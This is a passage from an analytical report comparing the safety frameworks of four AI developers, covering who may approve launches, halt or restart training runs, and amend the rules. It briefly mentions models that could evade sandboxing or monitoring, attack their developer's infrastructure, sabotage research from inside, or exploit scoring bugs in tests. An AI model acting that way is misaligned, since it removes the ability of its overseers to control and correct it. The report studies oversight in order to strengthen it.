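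The board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". This would let directors ask whether staff had followed the required process, but it doesn't assign them decisions about particular models. Meta doesn't require the two officers to tell the board before a launch. Unlike OpenAI, it also doesn't give the board explicit power to reverse their decision, so the directors would have to rely on their general authority over the company.

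### Who holds the two posts

Alexandr Wang is Meta's Chief AI Officer, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). He also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's Muse models, as Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026) reports. The person who approves a model's launch is therefore also responsible for producing models good enough to release.

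That is a serious conflict of interest, because a Chief AI Officer who refused a launch would delay his own laboratory's work, and Meta has staked so much on these models. Exame puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, which includes the AI systems Wang has to deliver. According to Witman, Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

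Combining the jobs has some merit, because the head of the laboratory should understand the models and can tell his own staff to stop training. Anthropic's chief executive has a similar conflict, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can probably withhold approval, whereas Meta's director apparently can't block a launch that Wang wants.

Wang's other known role, a seat on the board of Scale AI, has less bearing on launches. He co-founded the company, which prepares data for training AI, and Exame reports that he kept the seat when he left to join Meta in 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale as part of the same move.

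Meta doesn't name the Director of Alignment and Risk in the framework. The director is responsible for preparedness reports, Meta's published safety assessments of its releases, but the contacts listed on them aren't necessarily the director. The April report on the model Muse Spark lists Summer Yue and the July report on its successor lists Nathaniel Li, both without job titles. Without the director's name, outsiders can't check whether the director has other duties, such as running a research team that would benefit from a launch.

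### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

In version 1.1 of its framework, dated 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) gave "a leadership team" the power to approve releases and left "senior-level decision-makers" to make the final judgement of how much a model helped a would-be attacker. Version 2 improved on this by naming two posts. It also changed what Meta promised to do about training.

| Matter | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
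|---|---|---|
| Who approves a launch | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer, and perhaps the director alone |
| What makes a model Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Developing it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Development of a Critical model | Stop | Proceed only if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
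| While Meta investigates a possible Critical model | Pause | No explicit pause |
| What allows development to resume | Meta identifies adequate mitigations, or reassigns the model to a lower threshold | Meta completes its risk assessments and validates safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

Meta's old promise to stop development was conditional. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause its development, try to reduce the risk and investigate whether other obstacles would still prevent a catastrophe. If it found such obstacles, it could add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which might then move down to High. Otherwise, development would stay on hold until Meta had identified adequate mitigations.

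The old threshold was also very hard to reach. Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a competitor already offered an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the scenario and so could not be Critical.

In the change log for version 2, Meta describes the revision as a change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced version 2, calls it "more rigorous" and highlights stronger deployment decisions, but doesn't mention the change to the rule on development.

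### Is the new rule weaker?

Meta explains in section 3.3 what "within acceptable levels" requires. Development of a Critical model may continue only if the risk assessments are complete and Meta has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If those conditions aren't met, development must stop, which is much stricter than the phrase suggests on its own.

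Meta comes close to acknowledging this in Section 3.3, where it writes that the security a Critical model needs, including strict limits on who can reach its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". More people need to work with a model during development than those limits would allow, so a company that applied them would have to stop active work on the model even if no one separately ordered a halt.

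However, that sentence describes a practical obstacle that engineers might get around. A largely automated training run could perhaps continue with only a few people able to access the weights. The sentence also follows the description of models that are too dangerous to deploy, so it may not cover models that are Critical because developing them is dangerous. The condition about validated safeguards is a firmer basis for a halt because it explicitly applies to both kinds of model.

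The new rule is stricter than version 1.1 in two ways. Safeguards must now be in place and shown to work before development continues, whereas Meta previously only had to identify adequate mitigations. A model can also now be Critical because of what it might do during training, even if nobody plans to release it.

The new rule is weaker while Meta is still assessing how dangerous a model is. Version 1.1 called for a pause as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. Under version 2, the limit on development applies only once Meta has assessed the model as Critical. For loss of control, staff may need to do more threat modelling and write safety cases before they can tell whether a model is High or Critical. Version 2 does not explicitly require Meta to stop training during that work, which could take weeks, and the model may become more capable in the meantime.

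Meta's definition of development also creates a problem, because it covers "training, fine-tuning, and evaluating" a model before deployment. A complete halt would therefore stop the tests and safety training that could end the halt. Meta must intend an exception for that work but hasn't written one, whereas OpenAI's 2023 framework explicitly exempted work that made a model safer. A team that wanted to keep improving a Critical model could try to describe ordinary training as mitigation.

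### What "commercially practicable" qualifies

At the Critical level, Meta promises heightened access controls to prevent theft of the weights or tampering with them "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". That qualifier applies to security but not to the separate condition that development may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, so Meta can't cite it to argue that a halt would be too expensive.

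The "commercially practicable" qualifier could still affect a halt indirectly. Meta's statement that security is incompatible with active development assumes very strict controls. If Meta decided that locking most engineers out of a model wasn't commercially practicable, it could choose looser controls that are compatible with development. Meta would still need validated safeguards to continue.

Oddly, the corresponding entry for High models has no such qualifier. Read literally, the framework lets cost limit how well Meta protects the weights of its most dangerous models, but not those of less dangerous ones. Version 1.1 had the same pattern, so Meta may have carried it over.

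### Who finds the risk acceptable?

Meta doesn't specify who decides whether the risks of continuing to develop a Critical model are acceptable. Its threshold table gives the condition but no decision-maker, and section 3.3 refers only to "our risk assessments". Section 2.1.3 names the two officers, but its procedure covers the remaining risk before deployment and ends with a decision about deployment.

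The Chief AI Officer would most likely decide whether to continue, since he oversees the entire process and supervises the director, who would probably prepare the assessment. The two jointly assign the threshold, but this is weak evidence that both must agree to continue, because they assign it using tests of the model without safeguards, and the decision to continue depends on how much risk is left once the safeguards are working.

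Meta's framework implies a power to halt training and a power to permit a restart, and Wang probably holds both. If he doubted that a model was Critical, he could decline to assign it that threshold, and the limit on development would not apply. The director could object, but Meta doesn't say that an objection would suspend the training run.

### What the Muse Spark report discloses about approval

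Muse Spark was the first major test of version 2. Meta launched the model on 8 April, the day after the date on the framework, so most of its development must have come before Meta published the rules. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains why Meta considered the launch safe. Staff rated the model High for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, and moderate or lower with them.

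The report identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as "key decision-makers" for the risk thresholds. They coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with agreement on the scope of the deployment and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". Meta doesn't specify whose sign-off this was. The two officers may have given it, or the other teams may have endorsed the officers' decisions.

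The governance section doesn't identify who approved the release. The Chief AI Officer presumably did, but the report doesn't establish whether the director could have approved it alone. The framework requires preparedness reports to describe the governance processes that "recommended the model for deployment", so Meta could meet that requirement without naming the approver.

Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its product users before the final assessment. It had already done a preliminary assessment and switched on chemical and biological safeguards. The framework permits such trials, but neither document identifies who approves them.

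The test results left the decision-makers some room for judgement. The framework gives a maximum score of 50 percent on a test of harmful actions by AI agents as one example of a limit, and Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on what appears to be the same test. Two of the three competing models that Meta tested scored zero. Meta says that this limit applies only to models with certain other abilities and may change, so a worse score wouldn't necessarily have prevented the launch. The company also noted that Muse Spark wasn't yet used in the more autonomous ways that the test was meant to examine.

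Meta has disclosed less about later decisions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, covers a release to outside developers as well as Meta's own users. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model High for chemical and biological risks and couldn't rule out the same rating for cybersecurity. The governance section mentions "oversight and decision-making processes" but neither of the two officers. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), when Meta released Muse Wonder in October, it had published a model card rating the remaining risk as moderate or lower, but not yet the full safety report.

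## Who could stop a training run, and who could stop a launch?

None of the four frameworks explicitly gives anyone the power to halt a training run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each name an officer who approves launches, and Google requires approval from a body it doesn't identify.

Two invented cases show how this would affect someone who has to act. In the Friday case, a tester gets a result on Friday evening suggesting that a model has crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. The model is still in reinforcement learning and nobody plans to release it, but the run will continue all weekend. In the Tuesday case, a finished model is due for public release on Tuesday. It has reached one of the company's danger thresholds, and the safety staff think its safeguards are too weak and advise a delay, but the top executive wants to go ahead.

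The answers below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's, assuming that Meta hasn't replaced it. The companies' other rules may assign powers that the frameworks leave out. For example, OpenAI's companion document has a section on detecting and responding to critical safety incidents.

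### Does the Friday result count?

The tester first has to work out whether the framework covers the result. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. A Risk Report must discuss at least the threats in the table, so Anthropic could add hacking. A model that is good at hacking might also be better at the sabotage that the misalignment threshold describes. But that threshold is for systems that people already rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it probably excludes a half-trained model.

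Meta's framework has a cyber threshold but might not cover the model, because Meta defines frontier AI as a model it is "developing for deployment". Deployment includes use by Meta's own staff, so a model with no planned release would usually still count, though a pure research model that staff were never going to use might not.

If the framework applies, the tester still has to show that the model is Critical. One way to reach that rating depends on the "proposed deployment context", but nobody has proposed deploying this model. So the tester would have to argue that continuing to develop the model could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophic cyberattack, perhaps because the model could attack systems it can reach during training.

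OpenAI's Critical threshold fits the case much better because it covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google also has a Critical level for cyber misuse. Neither company decides from a score alone whether the model has crossed its threshold.

The result could also be wrong, because the model might have seen the answers in training or found a bug in the scoring. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompting may bring out more, which is a reason to take a high score seriously. Meta describes its early tests as "sensitive detectors for potential risk" and follows them with harder ones, so it presumably expects some false alarms. Neither framework specifies whether training should continue while staff check the result.

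### Who hears about it on Friday night?

None of the frameworks sets a deadline for telling anyone about the result. At OpenAI, the best route is probably the fast track, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a report urgently and its chair works with Leadership on an immediate response. But OpenAI writes only that "we can request" this, so the tester has no clear duty to request it.

At Meta, safety test results must eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, because they assign the threshold. Meta withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, so those teams can't tune a model to do well on them. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it also means the testers may not work with the people who can stop the run.

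It would make sense for an Anthropic tester to call the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), although the policy doesn't require it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gets regular briefings that cover test results, but one needn't happen that weekend. Google has escalation procedures, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google doesn't explain how they work.

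OpenAI requires security staff to be on call around the clock for models at the High level. According to the same commentary, Google's security standard for misuse thresholds gives 24-hour incident response as an example of expected protection. These teams look for security problems such as intruders and stolen weights. Neither framework gives them a role when a test suggests that the company's own model has become dangerous.

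### Who can stop the run, and who can restart it?

OpenAI's rule is the most direct. The company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable protections. The chief executive or a designated person would probably give the order, and the board could require it. But the rule applies only once someone has judged the model to be Critical, which nobody has done by Friday night.

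Meta has the same problem. It may continue developing a Critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards work, so the Chief AI Officer would presumably have to stop a run that didn't meet those conditions. The director may also be able to stop it indirectly. At the Critical level, Meta tightens access to the model's weights under controls "overseen by the Chief AI Officer and/or Director of Alignment and Risk". The "and/or" suggests that the director can oversee these controls alone. Locking engineers out would probably disrupt the run, because Meta considers such strict limits incompatible with active development. This may be the closest any of the four frameworks comes to giving a safety official an emergency power, but it too depends on a Critical rating.

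At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves "relevant" development decisions and could treat continuing the run as one of them. If the RSO refused approval, the run should stop. But a tester couldn't be sure that engineers would accept this interpretation outside working hours, especially for a risk for which the policy sets no threshold.

Google's framework may not require the company to halt training. Its rules on cyber misuse restrict external deployment, and training can continue if the company has adequately protected the model's weights.

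If nobody acts, training continues at all four companies. The model may become more capable in the meantime, and it would be hard to show that anyone had broken a rule. At OpenAI and Meta, the duty to stop depends on a rating that nobody has made yet, so a slow assessment delays both the duty and the decision.

The person who approves a halt would probably also have to approve a restart. That person would be the chief executive or his designee at OpenAI, the Chief AI Officer at Meta and perhaps the RSO at Anthropic. Google identifies no one. None of the companies clearly separates the power to halt from the power to restart, whereas the proposal for an imagined government project did.

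### Who prevails before the Tuesday launch?

The top executive would probably win a dispute at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to delay. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and can approve a launch that the director opposes. Meta's framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, but in practice Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, could presumably overrule a refusal.

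At Anthropic, an RSO who agrees with the safety staff can withhold approval, and the policy gives the chief executive no explicit way to proceed without it. If the RSO sides with the chief executive, the other safety staff can't block the launch. They can put their objections in the internal feedback on a Risk Report, which the board and the trust eventually receive, but a model can launch between reports.

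Google can launch a model at a Critical level only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, so an executive can't launch one just by overruling the safety staff. But the staff's advice doesn't bind that function, and the requirement may offer little protection if the executive chairs that function or chooses its members. According to the commentary on Google's framework, Google doesn't explain what happens when teams disagree.

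Staff have a better chance of stopping a launch if they can point to an unfinished step, because an executive can more easily call a risk acceptable than claim that a missing test or report exists. OpenAI requires a Capabilities Report before it deploys a covered model. Meta can't deploy a model with a provisional High rating for hacking until staff finish the harder tests. Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so the launch should wait if the analysis isn't ready.

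The executive might also argue that a rival already sells an equally dangerous model. At Anthropic, making that argument could help the staff, because the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if such an argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm this, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's. OpenAI doesn't give these judgements to a separate body, so the chief executive would presumably have the final say. The public acknowledgement is a useful constraint because he would have to defend the change to outsiders.

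### Would the board find out in time?

Anthropic's board would have to give approval before a launch only if the launch depended on a Risk Report that relied heavily on the risks posed by competitors. Otherwise, the board receives the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it, and the policy doesn't require anyone to notify the board of a launch between reports.

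OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information, but someone has to tell them about the dispute first. If a director hears early enough, the board might be able to act before customers have the model. Meta's board oversees compliance but isn't entitled to notice of a launch, and Google's framework doesn't mention Alphabet's board.

Formal complaints would probably be too slow. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of possible breaches promptly, but it updates the board on them only once a quarter. It also promises to notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, but an investigation might well not get that far within a day.

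Anthropic requires complaints about the RSO to go to at least one director, but it has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who overrules the staff in this case. Overruling them may not breach the policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had a channel for informal questions about possible violations, so staff could at least ask whether they had grounds for a complaint. Meta's planned reporting system would send a complaint about the Chief AI Officer's decision to the Chief AI Officer and two other recipients.

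A worried employee could contact a director privately. That may be the fastest route at all four companies, but the employee would have to know a director and be willing to take a personal risk.

### The answers side by side

The table uses "named", "implied" and "absent" as the opening section defined them. The references in brackets are to sections of each framework.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
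|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friday:** who must hear about the result? | Absent. The LTBT gets regular briefings (4, item 2) | Implied: the SAG and its chair (Appendix B, fast track) | Implied: unidentified people, through escalation (governance section) | Implied: Chief AI Officer and director (2.1.2) |
| Who may order a halt? | Implied at most: RSO (4, item 1) | Implied: CEO or designee, or the board (2.2, Appendix B) | Absent if the weights are secure. Otherwise implied, with no holder (risk acceptance for misuse) | Implied: Chief AI Officer (2.3, 3.3) |
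| What stops the run if nobody acts? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Who may permit a restart? | Implied at most: RSO (4, item 1) | Implied: CEO or designee (2.2, Appendix B) | Absent, or implied with no holder if security caused the halt (risk acceptance for misuse) | Implied: Chief AI Officer (2.3, 3.3) |
| **Tuesday:** who approves the launch? | Named: RSO (4, item 1), jointly with the CEO for plans based on a Risk Report (3.4, step 3) | Named: CEO or designee (Appendix B) | Implied: "the appropriate governance function" (risk acceptance for misuse) | Named: Chief AI Officer (2.3), perhaps the director alone (2.1.3) |
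| Who settles the disagreement? | Absent if the CEO and RSO disagree (3.4, step 3) | Named: CEO or designee (Appendix B) | Implied: unidentified people, through escalation (governance section) | Implied: Chief AI Officer (2.3) |
| Must the board hear before the launch? | Named only if competitors' risks play a major role in a Risk Report (3.4, step 5) | Absent. Its committee can ask for information (Appendix B) | Absent | Absent. The board oversees compliance (2.3) |
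| Who may reverse the launch? | Absent | Named: the board (Appendix B) | Absent | Absent |

### Why do launches have approvers when halts don't?

One possible explanation is that a launch is a scheduled decision. Staff have to prepare the product and open access to it, so the company can easily add an approval step. A training run already under way continues unless someone notices a problem, decides that it is serious and interrupts their colleagues' work.

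The frameworks are also vague about other interruptions, such as withdrawing a model that customers already use, as we would expect if this explains the pattern. When OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient. Meta promises to update its published report promptly if new circumstances materially change its risk assessment. Neither promise identifies anyone who must withdraw the model. OpenAI's board could order a withdrawal under its general power to reverse decisions, but the other three frameworks include no equivalent power.

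The explanation fits the start of a training run less well. A large pre-training run needs people, chips and a budget, so starting one is about as much a scheduled decision as a launch. The frameworks should therefore name someone who approves it, but only Anthropic's comes close, by having the RSO approve relevant development decisions.

Another explanation is that companies put approvals where they expect harm, and much of each framework concerns misuse by outsiders. Meta writes that catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological outcomes are more likely to come from adversarial use of models it has released. An emphasis on misuse would explain why launches get more attention than the start of training. But it doesn't explain the weak rules on withdrawal, since outsiders can already misuse a model that is on sale.

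Both explanations are probably partly right. Companies focused on launches because they were concerned about misuse, and a launch date was a convenient point at which to require approval. The misuse argument gets weaker as models become more able to act on their own. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use, so requiring approval only before a public launch offers less protection against it.

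A company could make the decision to halt a training run more like a launch decision by requiring fresh approval to continue at fixed checkpoints. OpenAI's September proposal on safety documentation would come close to this if it also named an approver. Checkpoints wouldn't be enough in the Friday case, because the next one might be weeks away and the tester would need someone who could stop the run that night.

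### Details that all four frameworks leave out

None of the frameworks names a deputy for emergencies, such as when the RSO is on a plane and the tester calls. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone to make decisions, and Meta's two officers can apparently stand in for each other on some matters. But a designation made for one launch may not cover halting a training run, and the tester may not know who the designated person is.

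The frameworks also set no time limit for deciding whether to halt. Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing a risky internal model applies only to publication. OpenAI's fast track is supposed to be urgent but sets no specific deadline. The 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August alarm system shows that the company can be more precise. A similar rule for test results would give Friday's tester a clear instruction.

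To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic bars its external reviewers, who can only comment, from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The same limits apply to the people above them in their own organisation. The policy has no comparable rule for the chief executive and the RSO, who make the decision, and the other three frameworks have none for their decision-makers either. Insiders could hardly meet the reviewers' standard, since they work for the company, but Anthropic could require an executive to stand aside if a bonus depended on the launch date.

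Meta sets the clearest conditions for resuming development of a Critical model, because it requires safeguards to be in place and shown to work. The frameworks give less guidance for cases where Friday's result turns out to be a mistake, which may be the most common way for a halt to end. At OpenAI, the SAG could presumably find that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and Meta's two officers could assign a lower rating. Neither company specifies how much evidence this would take. Without a standard, a company under commercial pressure could accept a plausible excuse for the score and clear the model.

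None of the frameworks lets the tester stop the run first and justify it later. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report possible breaches, and Meta plans to protect employees who report breaches in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful. But continuing the run on Friday night may be neither a breach nor unlawful, so a tester who stopped it might not be covered by these protections. If the result turned out to be a software bug, the tester would have interrupted an expensive run for nothing. Most people in that position would probably send a message and wait for a reply.

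### What an offshore platform does differently

Workers on American offshore oil and gas platforms have the power that the Friday tester lacks. In 2013, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement adopted a stop-work rule (30 CFR 250.1930). It requires operators to give everyone on the job the authority and responsibility to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent danger to people or the environment.

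Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge makes sure that the work stops safely. Many people can order a halt, but only a designated person on the facility can decide that the danger has passed and work can resume. Someone must record that decision in writing as soon as practical. Operators also have to train new workers in the procedure.

Under a similar rule, the tester could require the training team to stop. A named person would then review the result and decide whether to restart. The company would still need to adapt the trigger, because a high test score, unlike a gas leak, isn't an imminent danger. It could let staff stop a run whenever a model scored above a threshold the company had set in advance.

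Employees with this power could stop too many runs. To reduce that risk, a company could limit the power to testers, security staff and the engineers on duty, and require a senior reviewer to respond within a few hours. Training teams normally save checkpoints, so a short pause shouldn't destroy much work, though idle chips are expensive. I think that expense is justified at the highest danger threshold, where the company has said the potential harm is severe, but it would be harder to justify for every unusual result.

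Even on a platform, where regulations give workers stop-work authority, a junior worker may hesitate to overrule a manager. The rule still helps because it makes stopping work part of the worker's job and gives the worker something to cite if the manager complains.

### Authority and the off switch

A person can have authority to halt a training run without being able to do it themselves. If OpenAI's board mandated a halt, the directors would still need engineers to carry it out. An engineer with the right credentials may also be able to end the run with one command, but have no permission to use it for safety reasons.

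Security rules can make a training run harder to stop. OpenAI calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to tamper with a model. If the same rule applied to stopping a run, a tester working alone on Friday night would have to find a second person. A better arrangement would let one authorised person stop training and require at least two to restart it.

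Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and other worrying behaviour. This could help the company notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to decide what to do about it.

The technical means matter especially in the Friday case because the model may be good at breaking into computers. OpenAI warns that a model able to act independently and get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. It also lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model at the Critical level. An off switch that works on Friday might therefore be less reliable by Monday, which is a good reason not to wait until then to decide.

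In November 2026, OpenAI said that it could stop research workloads within 35 seconds. Its Preparedness Framework doesn't specify who may give that order.

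## Can the people bound by a framework change it, waive it or break it?

OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the framework that governs his own decisions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes, but the board has to approve them. At Meta, the two officers who decide on launches also maintain the text of their framework. Google doesn't identify who approves changes to its framework.

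A company can get around a rule by amending it, using an exception in the text, choosing a convenient reading of an unclear term, or breaking the rule and hoping that nobody reports it. Since January 2026, a California law has made it riskier for a company to break a framework it has published. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with that law, so the law may not apply to the policies described so far.

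### Who approves an amendment

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic also promised to publish the new text before it took effect and list the differences in a changelog. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0, quotes the same clause, so the procedure has existed since at least October 2024. The board still approves changes under version 3.4.

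Board approval is a real check because the two executives who apply the policy can't rewrite it alone. But the clause set no minimum notice, so Anthropic could have published a change and relied on it the same day. It had to consult the trust but didn't need its agreement.

Anthropic amends its policy often. Version 3.4 was the fifth in less than five months. Some of the changes were small. Version 3.3, adopted on 26 May, revised the danger threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and adjusted the rules on updates about individual models between Risk Reports. The company posts marked-up comparisons for most versions, but anyone who wants to know which rules applied to a particular decision still has to check the dates.

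The chief executive of OpenAI or his designee decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. OpenAI doesn't require board approval for a change or promise to publish it before it takes effect. The rewrite described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) would presumably go through this process.

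In principle, the chief executive could approve an amendment that deleted the board's power to reverse his decisions. The directors would still have their ordinary authority over the company and could use it to undo the amendment, but they would have to notice it first. This scenario is plausible, since version 2 dropped the 2023 beta's guarantee of monthly reports to the board.

Meta makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for updating its framework, under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, and promises to review it at least once a year. It doesn't specify who approves an update. Meta can also remove a catastrophic outcome or a threat scenario if "we determine" that it no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. A model's rating depends on those scenarios, so removing one could lower the rating from High to Moderate even if the model hasn't changed.

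Version 3.1 of Google's framework assigns no decisions, including decisions about amendments, to a named person or body. When Google removed the names of its three councils in September 2025, it didn't explain the change.

| Document | Who proposes or prepares changes | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | RSO, and in version 2.2 also the CEO | Board, after consulting the LTBT |
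| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not stated, but the SAG reviews proposals | CEO or designee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, but the Chief AI Officer supervises |

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. The amendment changed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required Anthropic to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft. The standard covered theft by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, with an exception for some insiders.

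Before the amendment, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anyone else posed only "basic" insider risk. After the amendment, Anthropic could meet the standard without protecting the weights against the employees best placed to steal them. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the threats, and only a footnote specified which employees it meant.

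Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably gets around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

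The second reason is sound but limited. The first is weaker. Even if few employees could steal the weights, one of them could post them online, and anyone with the right hardware could then run the model without safeguards. Even if most thieves would rather sell or keep the weights, as Anthropic could argue, showing that a jailbreak is the more likely route doesn't show that the insider risk is acceptable.

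The timing is also a problem, because relaxing the standard made Anthropic less likely to face the consequences of failing to meet it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic had to delete the weights of a model it couldn't protect. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

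Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog whether it could have met the older standard, though it may well have been able to. Outsiders can't tell whether the company first concluded that the protection was unnecessary or first found that it couldn't provide it in time, because the amendment would have looked the same either way.

The chief executive and the RSO proposed changes to the policy and also made "the ultimate determination" on whether the company's safeguards satisfied it. The board had more control over the policy's wording than over a launch, because it had to approve those changes but only had to be told of the determination before the company went ahead.

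Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by applying the new standard only to models whose safety testing began after the amendment. That would sometimes mean meeting an outdated requirement for one more launch, which seems worthwhile if it lets people outside the company trust the rules.

### What an amendment can remove without much notice

The release of Claude Opus 4 also drew attention to an older change. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about the stricter ASL-4 level. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF, although the company's version history page didn't explicitly highlight it.

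Anthropic's two accounts of version 2.1, released in March 2025, support this. In the changelog attached to the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On its public updates page, it described the same revision as adopting a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Both accounts are accurate, but a reader of the updates page would not have learned about the commitment that the new one replaced.

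Amendments can also take away somebody's powers. In version 2.2, a footnote allowed the RSO to limit further training if a model was just below a danger threshold. Normally the company could increase effective compute fourfold before the next full assessment, but the RSO could set a lower limit until stronger safeguards were ready. The power was narrow, but these documents rarely give a named official any control over training. Version 3.0 replaced the system of thresholds and levels that the footnote depended on, and version 3.4 doesn't state who can halt a run.

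### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

A company can also use an exception already written into its framework. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must find that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than that developer. It must also share information to support its claim to be more protective.

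Suppose a rival sells a model that helps novices make biological weapons, and its filters miss half of dangerous requests. OpenAI has a similar model whose filters miss one request in a hundred. If OpenAI loosened its filters to miss one in five, it would still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, because a determined attacker would already be using the rival's model.

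That argument is easier to make the more careless the rival is. The requirement to stay more protective is supposed to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does stop OpenAI from matching the rival. But OpenAI can compare itself with a single developer, even the worst in the industry. Two companies with similar clauses could also take turns lowering their safeguards, each to slightly above the other's latest level. The limit on overall risk should eventually stop them, as long as they add up the effects of all the steps instead of judging each one separately.

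OpenAI sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement, so the acknowledgement might come after the launch. OpenAI also doesn't promise to restore the original safeguards if the rival improves its own.

The chief executive would presumably decide whether to use the clause, with advice from the SAG. OpenAI could easily have added an independent view by letting the board's Safety and Security Committee judge the effect on overall risk.

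The clause might also affect training. OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard. If a rival had already built such a model with weak protections, OpenAI could try to use section 4.3 to set a lower standard and end the halt sooner. The text refers to safeguards in general and doesn't exclude this use.

OpenAI may not need the exception. When the SAG judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and any public evidence of how well those models are protected. A dangerous model already on the market could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in a routine review, where none of the three conditions applies. The two provisions are hard to separate in practice. If OpenAI kept its written requirements but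 accepted weaker evidence that it had met them, it could avoid the public acknowledgement.

### How the other companies treat rivals

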